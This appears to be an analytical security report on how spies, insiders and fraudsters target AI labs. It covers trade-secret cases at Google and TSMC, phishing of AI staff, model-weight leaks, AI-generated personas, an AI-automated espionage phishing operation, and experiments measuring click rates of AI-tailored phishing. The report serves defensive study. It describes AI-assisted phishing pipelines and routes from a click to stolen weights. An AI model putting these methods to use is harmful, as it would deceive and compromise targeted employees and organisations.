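The case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is better established because a jury has heard the evidence. A grand jury first indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors said he had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese AI companies. They later expanded the case, and in January 2026 a San Francisco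 jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

Ding took designs for Google's AI chips and the machines built around them, along with the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A company needs all of this to train a large model efficiently, but none of it contains model weights.

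According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files in May 2022. That June, the chief executive of a young Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. The first known uploads came before the first known offer, which suggests that such cases don't always start with a recruiter. Ding spent several months in China raising money for the company, and by May 2023 he had founded and was leading another. He also applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China match the international level of computing infrastructure.

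Ding kept his job at Google throughout. Google monitored transfers out of its network, yet the main series of uploads lasted about a year. In December 2023 the company noticed further uploads and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned shortly afterwards. Google then learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company, and reviewed his past network activity. Investigators also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google building, which made Ding appear to be at work while he was in China.

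Several of these signs were available early. A long stay abroad, an outside executive post and steady uploads to a personal account could each have had an innocent explanation. The information was also scattered among a manager who knew about the travel, a security system that held the transfer logs, and investors in Beijing who knew about the company. Google connected the signs only after someone questioned Ding about the later uploads.

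At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access still increases a company's exposure to theft. It gives a recruiter thousands of possible sources, and an employee who intends to steal a document does nothing unusual by opening it.

### Other insiders and a rival's lawsuit

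In a case about processor secrets, prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers in February 2026 with obstruction of justice and with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that some of the confidential data went to Iran. According to the indictment, Google's security systems flagged one engineer's activity in 2023, and the company cut off that engineer's access. Prosecutors allege that the group continued, partly by photographing a work computer's screen at another company. The charges, which are only allegations, describe people who already knew and trusted one another.

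A case at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, comes closer to recruitment. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC engineers over secrets about its newest manufacturing process. They alleged that one had left for a subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker, and then asked two former colleagues still at TSMC for confidential information to help the new employer sell TSMC more equipment. TSMC had noticed unusual access to files and reported it. Tokyo Electron dismissed the employee and said it had found no sign of the information reaching third parties.

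The two engineers in that case knew who was asking for secrets and had worked with that person, who therefore didn't need an invented identity. A stranger using an AI-generated persona would have to build similar trust or impersonate someone the target already trusts. Court cases from the chip industry provide little evidence of how hard that is.

Engineers often move between AI companies, which makes ordinary job changes hard to tell apart from theft. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained xAI's secrets through former xAI employees. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit without letting xAI amend it again, because xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The suit was a commercial dispute and does not belong in a count of espionage cases, because a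 count that included every accusation a lab makes against a departing employee would mostly measure competition for staff.

### Phishing emails to AI staff in 2024

In May 2024 Proofpoint, an American email security company, reported a small phishing campaign against AI experts in the United States. The sender used a free email account, claimed to have run into problems with an AI tool, and asked the recipient to look at the attached questions or pass them to a technical colleague. Opening the attachment could install SugarGh0st, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to be connected to one leading American AI organization, which it did not name. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI.

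That October, OpenAI described emails sent to its employees by someone posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help with errors. The attachment carried the same program. OpenAI attributed the emails to SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of working from China. After a tip from an outside source, its security team contacted the employees it believed were targets and found that existing filters had kept the messages out of their corporate inboxes. The group had also written to personal addresses, which company filters don't protect.

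The two reports may well describe the same emails. Proofpoint had used almost the same name for the group, and the pretext and malicious program match. If the emails are the same, counting them as two campaigns would exaggerate how often the public evidence shows outsiders targeting AI staff.

The pretext was well chosen, because people who build a widely used product expect complaints, and a polite one gives no reason for alarm. The sender asked for a few minutes of help, a smaller favor than the paid essays that recruiters have commissioned. A person could have written the message without AI. SweetSpecter used ChatGPT for tasks such as researching software flaws and getting help with scripts, and OpenAI found and banned its accounts. OpenAI did not report that the group had used ChatGPT to write the emails to its staff.

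These events are more than two years old, and the models an attacker could use today are far more capable. The 2024 emails are useful mainly as a baseline. A group that OpenAI suspected of having foreign backing emailed the company's staff a short, generic story with a malicious attachment, and email filters stopped the messages sent to work accounts.

### The cases by route, target and discovery

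| Case | Route | Target | AI's part | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged) | Witting insider; a job offer from a Saudi royal, but no proven recruitment to spy | Executives' conversations | Tools allegedly used to find the room, build the recorder and transcribe recordings | Staff found the recorder |
| Ding, Google (convicted) | Witting insider, apparently acting for himself | Designs for AI chips and data centers | No AI persona or AI-written approach alleged | Google noticed later uploads, then learned of his company |
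| Three engineers, Google and others (charged) | Witting insiders who knew one another | Processor secrets | None known | Google's security systems flagged one of them |
| TSMC (charged in 2025) | Witting sources, allegedly recruited by a former colleague | Chip manufacturing process | None known | TSMC noticed unusual file access |
| Phishing of AI staff, 2024 | Tricking an employee into one harmful action | Control of employees' computers, probably to reach unpublished AI research | No evidence that AI wrote the emails | Email screening and an outside tip |

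The Ding and Alfozan cases fit the four routes poorly, because all four begin with an attacker who exploits a person. Ding seems to have exploited his own access, and if a court convicts Alfozan, he may have done the same. Training employees to recognize fake recruiters would have done little in either case, whereas limits on access and checks on unusual transfers apply regardless of an insider's motive.

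These cases also came to light differently from the Tesla case, in which an employee reported the bribe. Monitoring of files or network activity exposed the cases at Google and TSMC, and at OpenAI someone found a physical object. No public account of the insider cases begins with an employee reporting a suspicious approach. This doesn't necessarily mean that reporting rarely works, because approaches that employees turn down seldom reach a court.

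None of the cases in the table involves a generated voice or face, or someone getting hired under a false identity, although North Korean workers have taken remote jobs at other technology companies that way. The AI companies' own cases therefore do not directly test the newer techniques.

### Leaks of model weights

None of these cases involved a deceived or recruited employee handing over a frontier model's weights. The two best-known leaks of weights happened through people outside the company that had trained the model.

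Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread too widely to be recalled. Meta has not publicly identified the person responsible, so it is unclear whether they had obtained access honestly. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to come from Mistral, a French AI company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

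Both leaks started from copies that the developer had chosen to share. A lab that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids that risk, but a lab that gives copies to customers or partners also depends on those organizations' employees. An attacker can approach these employees just as easily, and they may never have had the lab's training or background checks.

Someone may have stolen frontier weights by deceiving or recruiting an employee, even though the public cases don't show it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab may not notice the theft, and a lab that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A state that obtained the weights could run the model privately for years without revealing that it had them. However, the public cases are also what one would expect if weights were still harder to steal than documents and conversations.

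## How spies and fraudsters have been seen using AI to approach people

Spies and fraudsters have already used AI-generated faces, text and video on targets outside the AI industry. Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can examine what their customers type, and from police, who hear from people who have been approached or robbed.

### A generated face on LinkedIn

In March 2019, someone using a LinkedIn profile in the name of Katie Jones began inviting foreign policy specialists to connect. The profile pictured a red-haired woman in her thirties and listed a job at a leading Washington think tank. Satter (2019) exposed the profile that June in *Experts*, an Associated Press story, and reported that experts believed software had generated the face. A generated portrait isn't a photo of a real person, so a suspicious recipient can't find the original with an image search.

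NATO StratCom COE (2019), a strategic communications research center in Latvia, counted 52 people who accepted the invitation, including a former American defense attaché in Moscow and a senior State Department official. Satter interviewed more than 40 of the 52, and none admitted to receiving a direct message from the profile. Someone spotted the fake in early April, possibly before its owner had made any requests.

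Only the profile's face is known to have come from AI, and the only known response was that people accepted the profile as a contact. Even that was useful, because each prominent contact made the profile look more trustworthy to the next person.

### Consultancies written with ChatGPT

By 2025 operators were also writing with AI. That June, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of the company's periodic reports on banned accounts, described a small network it named "VAGue Focus". The users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. They posed as employees of Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group, which they elsewhere described as fronts for collecting intelligence.

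OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes users who mostly had ChatGPT write social media posts and biographies for personas. ChatGPT also translated their messages from Chinese into English. One message offered $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy, and others offered money for classified documents. Some messages appeared on social media as replies to journalists and researchers. As far as the case study shows, people still wrote the Chinese text, decided what to ask for and ran the accounts. OpenAI had too little evidence to judge whether any approaches worked.

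The cover was uneven. The English version of the consultancy's website still had the Chinese characters for "contact us" in its menu. Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X, but the account was created in 2014 under another name and had been inactive for most of the time since. OpenAI considered this typical of hijacked and reused accounts. Operators can use a language model to write a biography in seconds, but they still need an old account if they want the persona to have a ten-year history.

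Eight months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described accounts, again probably from China, whose users presented themselves as employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly based in Hong Kong. They asked ChatGPT for emails inviting state-level American officials and policy analysts to give paid consultations. The emails were meant to flatter the recipient, promise good money for vaguely described work, and move the conversation quickly to a video call. In one case a user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that the model could tailor the message.

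The user of one of the accounts also asked for help installing FaceFusion, a face-swapping program, and said they wanted to use its live function. They claimed to be a novice and asked for simple instructions, which ChatGPT supplied from the program's public documentation. This fits the plan to move targets to video, although OpenAI did not report that anyone used the program on a call. A person would still have to do the talking during a live face swap.

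People therefore chose the recipients and would have had to hold any conversations themselves. OpenAI found no sign of a reply and could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

### The FBI's account

The FBI (2026) released a video in March featuring Roman Rozhavsky, who leads its counterintelligence division. According to the law firm Steptoe, Rozhavsky said that foreign officers and their proxies now approach Americans through AI-generated personas and online consulting companies. They may first ask for a harmless research paper, then later for classified data or a company's proprietary information.

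In June, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 web domains belonging to fake consultancies, the first dating from November 2023. The consultancies advertised jobs for current and former government and military staff. The operators used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. People responded, and the operators paid them well for reports and pressed them for "insider" information.

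Lybrand reports in *FBI seizes over a dozen websites* that the FBI's affidavit lists seven unnamed people recruited through the sites, and that the operators sent payments to recruits' American accounts. It is unclear whether anyone handed over classified material. The FBI believes the operators worked for the Chinese government, knowingly or not. The operators deny that any government was involved, and China's embassy in Washington called the spying allegations fabricated.

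Rozhavsky presented the seizures as evidence of Chinese intelligence using AI to recruit people. The published details mention generated photographs and, in Lybrand's account, videos, but they do not establish that AI wrote the messages or conducted the conversations. The work was also sometimes careless. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), from a Washington research institute, points out that one firm's supposed staff had the names of characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*. Seven people joined the scheme anyway, which suggests that a cover story doesn't have to survive much checking if the work looks easy and the pay is good.

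Some targets did become suspicious, more because of the payments than because of flaws in the generated faces. An FBI official told the Associated Press that much of the information came from people who found it strange to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online service, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Seizes 13 Websites That Officials Say Were Used by China*.

### Phishing and scams that run partly by themselves

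A Russian-speaking operator automated much more of its work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this actor GTG-20006 and considers the evidence consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers.

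Claude collected public information and helped build lists of people to target. Automated workflows then registered web domains, set up the servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims. Other agents monitored whether security products had detected the operator's malware, and rebuilt it if they had. The human operator set the direction and intervened mainly to refine the workflows' instructions.

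The attackers got in mainly through device code phishing, a form of login takeover. An attacker starts a genuine sign-in to a cloud email service and tricks the victim into approving it, which gives the attacker access to the account without a fake password page.

Unlike the ChatGPT cases, this one has known victims. The email campaign stole mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Anthropic does not say how many people received a message, so the campaign's success rate can't be compared with that of phishing done by hand. The operation also used hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and other hacking methods, so not everything it stole can be credited to persuasive writing. For a frontier lab, the relevant finding is that one operator could run many steps together, from choosing a recipient to using the stolen access.

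The closest example in these reports of software taking over a long conversation is a romance scam, probably in Cambodia, that OpenAI described in February 2026. Advertisements for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to Telegram, a messaging app. There, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A supposed mentor later pressed each victim to pay for a series of "tasks".

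The scammers' own messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify these figures. The business had separate teams for finding customers, receiving them and supervising the work, and staff calculated how much money to demand from each victim at the end. OpenAI thought that where and how scammers reached people mattered a great deal to a scam's success, however much AI they used. The chatbot's task was easy in this case because the men had clicked on an advertisement for romance. A recruiter approaching an engineer would have to start with someone who wasn't looking for a relationship, and get something harder to hand over than money.

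### A video call full of fake colleagues

Fraudsters have also used generated faces to trick an employee into transferring money. In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The worker suspected phishing but was reassured by a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake. The worker made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

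Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made the fakes from existing footage of the real people. According to the police, the figures on screen asked the worker for a self-introduction and gave orders, but did not really converse before the call ended abruptly. The fraudsters then kept in contact through messages and further calls. The case is strong evidence that fabricated video can overcome an employee's suspicion, but it provides only weak evidence that a fake colleague could have answered questions at that time.

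A similar attempt at the carmaker Ferrari failed in July 2024. Bloomberg reported that a caller imitating the chief executive's voice told a manager about a confidential acquisition. The manager asked for the title of a book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Both cases show that such a call needs more than a good likeness, though live face-swapping has since become easier to obtain. Arup's worker could complete the transfers alone on a superior's instruction. Someone asking a lab's infrastructure engineer to change access to a model's weights would need to know which system to name, who normally approves the change, and how to answer a technical objection.

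### North Korean workers with borrowed identities

The longest deceptions known to have involved AI are those of North Koreans who get remote technology jobs under false names. They work mainly to earn wages for their government, and the money helps fund its weapons programs. They also pose an insider threat to their employers, according to the joint government alert *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (IC3, 2026).

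Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites a US Treasury estimate that North Korean IT worker schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. The estimate covers all the schemes' revenue, and nobody has published how much of it depended on AI. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged 14 people with helping the workers get jobs at American companies. The operation also led to two arrests and the seizure of 187 devices, according to *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026).

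OpenAI saw suspected members of these schemes use ChatGPT throughout the hiring process. In its June 2025 report, it described scripts that produced résumés tailored to particular job descriptions, with consistent work histories and references. Users also asked for answers to application questions, coding tests and live interview questions. The core group still recruited people in the United States to receive company laptops, which workers elsewhere could operate remotely. It also appears to have hired contractors to complete applications. OpenAI could not tell how many applications succeeded.

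AI can also help these workers after they are hired. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operators were holding engineering jobs even though they seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. If that is right, AI has weakened one of the older limits on the scheme, the supply of people skilled enough to do the jobs.

The faked faces have been less impressive. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains employees to recognize social engineering, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI, and passed a background check and four video interviews. A real person sat through the interviews, so the altered photograph only had to resemble that person. Soon after the company's laptop arrived, its security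 software detected someone loading malicious programs. KnowBe4 isolated the machine and said the new hire had gained no access to its data.

Later accounts also describe schemes that combine AI with human help. Mascellino (2026) reported in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the security company Nisos infiltrated a North Korean cell that used AI in interviews and relied on a laptop farm, a place in the United States where an accomplice keeps employers' computers running. The FBI has advised employers to watch for face-swapping in video interviews, according to ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises*.

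*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a different cell that was still hiring people just to talk. It chose one new recruit as a "caller" for her spoken English, though she had no technical skills or interview experience. Within days the cell gave her a persona and put her in an interview with a client's chief executive, while others did the technical work. McKenzie, an independent researcher, had talked their way into the cell's Slack workspaces. This is one investigator's account of one group, but it is evidence against the idea that generated voices and faces have already replaced the person in the interview.

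RAND's low estimates for planting a candidate assumed years of training. North Korea's schemes take less preparation and work at ordinary companies, but they are a government program, so they don't show that a small criminal group could do the same. A lab that hires carefully may be a much harder target than a company filling a remote contract quickly, but the lab's suppliers may not be.

### What AI companies and police can see

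AI companies and police see different parts of these operations. OpenAI could read the drafts of the Nimbus emails but couldn't see whether they reached anyone. The FBI could interview people whom the fake consultancies had paid, but investigators can't reliably tell from a finished message whether a person or a model wrote it. A full account of an AI-assisted recruitment would need both the operators' prompts and the target's side of the conversation, and no public case has both.

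An AI company also can't see what its customers do with other companies' models. When someone runs an openly released model on their own computer, the developer has no record of the prompts and no account to ban. OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user returned weeks later with material suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that the user's reports also mentioned Chinese models running locally.

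Published cases are a poor sample even of the activity AI companies see. The VAGue Focus users told ChatGPT that their organizations were intelligence fronts, which made them easier to identify than someone asking for an ordinary business email, so careful operators are probably underrepresented. Anthropic says it selects its most notable and novel cases, so GTG-20006 should not be taken as typical. The reports establish that people have tried these methods, but not how common the methods are or how often they work.

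### Which steps became cheaper

The basic fake consultancy scheme has barely changed since Dickson Yeo used it, but AI has reduced the work in some parts much more than in others.

| Step | What AI has been seen doing | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a cover | Generating portraits, biographies and posts | Set up websites and obtain established accounts or stolen identities |
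| Finding targets | Researching organizations and building lists | Decide whose access was worth having |
| Making contact | Translating and tailoring messages; sending phishing emails automatically | Choose the offer and, in the consultancy cases, run the accounts |
| Building trust | Handling part of the conversation in a romance scam | Speak on calls and take over from the chatbot |
| Paying a source | Nothing in the published cases | Move money without alarming the recipient |
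| Using what they obtained | Extracting and sorting stolen data | Decide what to steal and review the results |

AI most clearly reduces the work of creating a cover and making contact, which already took fairly little effort. Yeo's fake job advertisement drew plenty of résumés without AI, so writing it faster would have helped him little. AI helps more when an operator writes poor English or wants to send a different message to each of several hundred people. VAGue Focus and Nimbus both fit that description better than Yeo, who spoke English and could meet his recruits in person.

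Building trust took up far more of the handlers' time in the older cases. No published spy case shows AI handling the whole process from the first message to the target disclosing a secret, and the romance scam covers only part of that process, with targets who were easier to engage. Still, a recruiter who could hand most of the routine correspondence to AI would gain a good deal, because one person could keep many possible sources interested and step in only for the promising ones.

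AI may also be changing how spies assess stolen material, a task for which Yanjun Xu relied on aviation experts. GTG-20006 used AI to extract and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, including material from drone manufacturers. Sorting files is easier than judging an engineer's answer during a conversation, but a recruiter with a model that could do both would not need an expert on hand.

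## Experiments on phishing messages written by AI

Reports of real attacks rarely include the number of people who ignored the message. Researchers can measure this by sending AI-written phishing emails with links to a harmless page. They usually report a click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link.

### A test on 7,700 university employees

In August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues presented *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Their study was the largest field experiment so far on phishing emails that AI tailors to each recipient. The recipients were 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students.

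Given only an email address, the researchers' program entered it into a search engine and downloaded the first five results. One language model extracted information about the person from these pages, and another turned it into a profile. Other models chose a suitable sender from a list of invented people and wrote the email, usually about an academic matter such as a conference or a possible collaboration. All the models were small and openly released, and ran on the researchers' own hardware.

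The searches found public information about 4,010 employees. The researchers sent 3,310 of them AI-tailored emails and randomly chose 600 others to receive generic ones for comparison. For the remaining 100, a senior security researcher wrote each email by hand, with five minutes to read about the person and two minutes to write. Employees with no public information all received generic emails. The generic emails were either a password-reset notice written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

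The table gives the click rates beside those from a smaller experiment in 2024, which used volunteers.

| Email | University employees (7,741) | Volunteers (101) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% (79 of 1,918 delivered) | 12% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% (65 of 1,735) | Not tested |
| Tailored by AI | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 54% |
| Tailored by AI, then checked by a person | Not tested | 56% |
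| Written by a human expert | 24.2% (24 of 99), each tailored | 54%, one email for the whole group |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0 percent for the AI-tailored emails because they divide by the number sent, including those that never arrived. They also write that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, which overstates the AI's effect. Their ratio of 2.74 matches their counts only if the tailored group includes the emails a person wrote. Most of the generic emails also went to employees about whom no information was public, and these employees clicked on generic emails less often than the others did. Among employees with public information, 10.4 percent clicked on an AI-tailored email and 5.9 percent on a generic one, so tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the lead author's institute, gives a ratio of 2.4.

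The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content, which they suspected the model had made up. Some profiles also mixed up people with similar names. The paper gives no overall error rate, so it is unclear how many people received emails with false details about themselves.

Data protection officers at the university and at the researchers' own institution approved the experiment. Neither institution has an American-style ethics review board. The university's staff council had approved the compulsory phishing training that included the experiment. Employees did not give individual consent and could not opt out. The researchers recorded clicks anonymously so that nobody could be punished for clicking.

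Employees received training material and a warning a week before the first emails, which probably made them more careful. However, the university exempted the sender from its spam filter, so more emails reached them than a real attacker could count on.

### Why the volunteers clicked so much more

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) describe their 2024 experiment in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people through campus flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The volunteers also gave their affiliation and field of work, which made it easier for the program to find the right person online. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88 percent of the volunteers and described the wrong person for 4 percent. Employees in Braunschweig, by contrast, were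 at work, had just received a warning about phishing, and had given the researchers no information about themselves.

Heiding and colleagues also used much more capable models than the small ones in Braunschweig, with GPT-4o for research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing. Nobody has tested both sets of models on the same recipients, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the recipients.

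The volunteer groups were also small, at about 25 people each, so a measured rate of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 70 percent.

The tie between AI and human experts is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. In Braunschweig, the human expert tailored each email, and the expert's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's.

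*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 112 participants. Emails written by GPT-4 had click rates of 30 to 44 percent, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules. AI seems to have caught up by the next experiment, but part of the change is that the click rate for the human experts' emails was lower.

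The volunteers' click rates have since appeared in descriptions of real attacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues' *SoK*, a 56-study review revised in 2026, cites an industry report that AI-enabled phishing operations achieve click rates of up to 54 percent, compared with roughly 12 percent for traditional campaigns. Both figures match the volunteers' rates, so the claim may well be based on a few dozen people in an experiment.

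### When personal details backfire

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the amount of personal detail in a phishing email matters. They recruited 180 American workers online and told them they would judge simulated phishing emails written by AI. The participants described their jobs, and GPT-4o used these descriptions to write eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level gave only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's name and a shared project.

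The participants produced 1,436 usable ratings. The share who said they would open the link was 31.9 percent at the lowest level of detail and 43.0 percent at the highest. Each extra level raised the odds of that answer (the chance of giving it divided by the chance of not giving it) by 28 percent. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest, which suggests that a coworker's name and a real project persuade people more than a job title does.

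Wrong details made people suspicious because they could compare the email with what they knew about their own work. One participant rejected an email about lesson plans because their job didn't involve any, and another pointed out that their workplace had no events team. A third of the comments about personal details were negative. Participants also noticed when a request came through the wrong channel, such as an emailed link supposedly from a colleague who would normally call or use Microsoft Teams. An email written by a language model can name a project correctly and still look suspicious if it doesn't match how people at the company communicate.

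More detail also seemed to make people less likely to report the email. Among those who would not open the link, the share who would report it fell from 37 percent at the lowest level of detail to 28 percent at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. Participants were answering a survey about emails they knew were fake, so the results are better evidence of which details help an attacker than of how many people would click.

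Models often invent details when they have little information about the target. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used posts from 200 public Instagram profiles to generate 17,916 emails with five models. It found that 10 to 15 posts gave a model enough context. But a typical email included only one or two real details about the person, and the model invented most of the other names and places.

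Seventy people then rated samples for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75, compared with 3.11 for ordinary office emails and 4.44 for real phishing emails. However, the raters didn't know the intended recipients, so they couldn't recognize an invented friend or event. The real phishing emails came from a collection of reported phishing, so somebody had already found them suspicious. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues sent nothing to the Instagram users themselves.

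In Braunschweig, only 6.3 percent of the employees with the most public information clicked on an AI-tailored email, compared with 12.4 percent of the other employees who received one. About 5.5 percent of the employees with the most public information clicked on generic emails, so tailoring barely raised their click rate. Czybik and colleagues think that longer profiles led the models to paraphrase and drift off topic, losing the specific facts that make an email convincing. If so, a better model could fix the problem. Another possible explanation is that well-known researchers are harder to fool, perhaps because they receive so many invitations from strangers.

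### What three cents buys

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to generate 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. Most of that was the estimated cost of renting a graphics processor, which took about 45 seconds to generate each email. Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents per email, and needed 34 minutes to research and write a comparable one by hand. The Instagram emails cost less than a cent each to generate. None of these figures includes the work of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at about 260 hours. They estimated that an attacker seeking money would need to target at least 2,800 people to make up for that work. Their calculation doesn't cover espionage, where the payoff is hard to express in dollars.

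The time saved by automation matters less if an attacker already knows whom to target. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to a frontier model's weights. Writing to 30 people by hand, at 34 minutes each, would take 17 hours, which any serious criminal group or intelligence service can spare. Automation helps more when the attacker doesn't know who has access and so writes to the whole company and its suppliers, or when the attacker can't write a convincing email.

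### From a click to a copy of the weights

A click alone usually gives the attacker very little. Unless the link exploits a flaw in the recipient's browser, the attacker still needs the recipient to do something else, and then has to get past the company's other protections. The table shows an attack that begins with taking over a login.

| What has to happen | What could prevent it | What the experiments measured |
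|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the inbox | Email filters | One university's filter, using emails with harmless links |
| The recipient clicks | Suspicion or lack of interest | Click rates at universities; survey answers from workers |
| The recipient enters a password, approves a sign-in or opens a malicious file | Second thoughts; limits on which programs can run | Nothing |
| The attacker can use the stolen login | A second login factor; checks on the device | Nothing |
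| The account leads to the weights | Least privilege; separate networks | Nothing |
| The attacker gets permission to copy them | Two-person authorization | Nothing |
| Terabytes of data leave the company | Transfer limits and monitoring | Nothing |
| Nobody intervenes in time | Employees' reports; a quick response by the security team | Only whether survey participants said they would report |

The evidence on filters is mixed. When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. But those emails contained no malicious program, unlike the emails OpenAI's filters stopped in 2024. A language model may be a better filter for well-written text. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged about 97 percent of them. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but they tested only 18. A company that receives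 thousands of emails a day would need a much larger test to know whether the rate of false alarms was acceptable.

Researchers know almost nothing about what people do after clicking a link in an AI-written email. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of how often a click leads to a successful phishing attack, so they borrowed a figure from online marketing, where a median of 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a sale or similar result. That figure is weak evidence of how likely an engineer is to enter a password. Participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues often became suspicious when an email asked for passwords or sensitive documents, which suggests that many people who click would not go on to provide them.

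The automated phishing by GTG-20006 shows that some people go further, but an attacker who has stolen mail must still take several more steps to reach a frontier model's weights. No lab has published an experiment that follows an AI-written email through those steps.

An attacker could avoid needing a stolen login by persuading an authorized engineer to change a permission or copy a file. This attack has fewer steps, but each request is much bigger than asking someone to look at a conference page. None of these experiments tested requests like changing a permission or copying a file.

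### Would lab staff respond the same way?

Click rates would probably be lower at a frontier lab than at a university, because lab employees know what language models can write and many have been warned that foreign governments want their work. Many lab researchers also have a large public record of papers and talks, as did the Braunschweig employees who clicked least. Technical knowledge may help too, but this is hard to confirm. Technology and computer science was the largest field among the 2024 volunteers, at 28 percent, but Heiding and colleagues didn't break down click rates by field. Francia and colleagues found no reliable link between people's answers and their age, earlier experience of phishing or confidence in spotting it, but their sample may have been too small to detect one.

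Other differences favor the attacker. Papers, public code and conference programs show who works with whom and on what, so an attacker can get right the kinds of details that persuaded people most in the survey. Lab researchers also receive many genuine messages from strangers about collaborations, talks and jobs, so a phishing message on one of these subjects would be less likely to stand out. A state that wants a particular model's weights can spend far more time on one engineer than the seven minutes per person that produced a 24 percent click rate in Braunschweig. Today's models are also far more capable than any used in these experiments.

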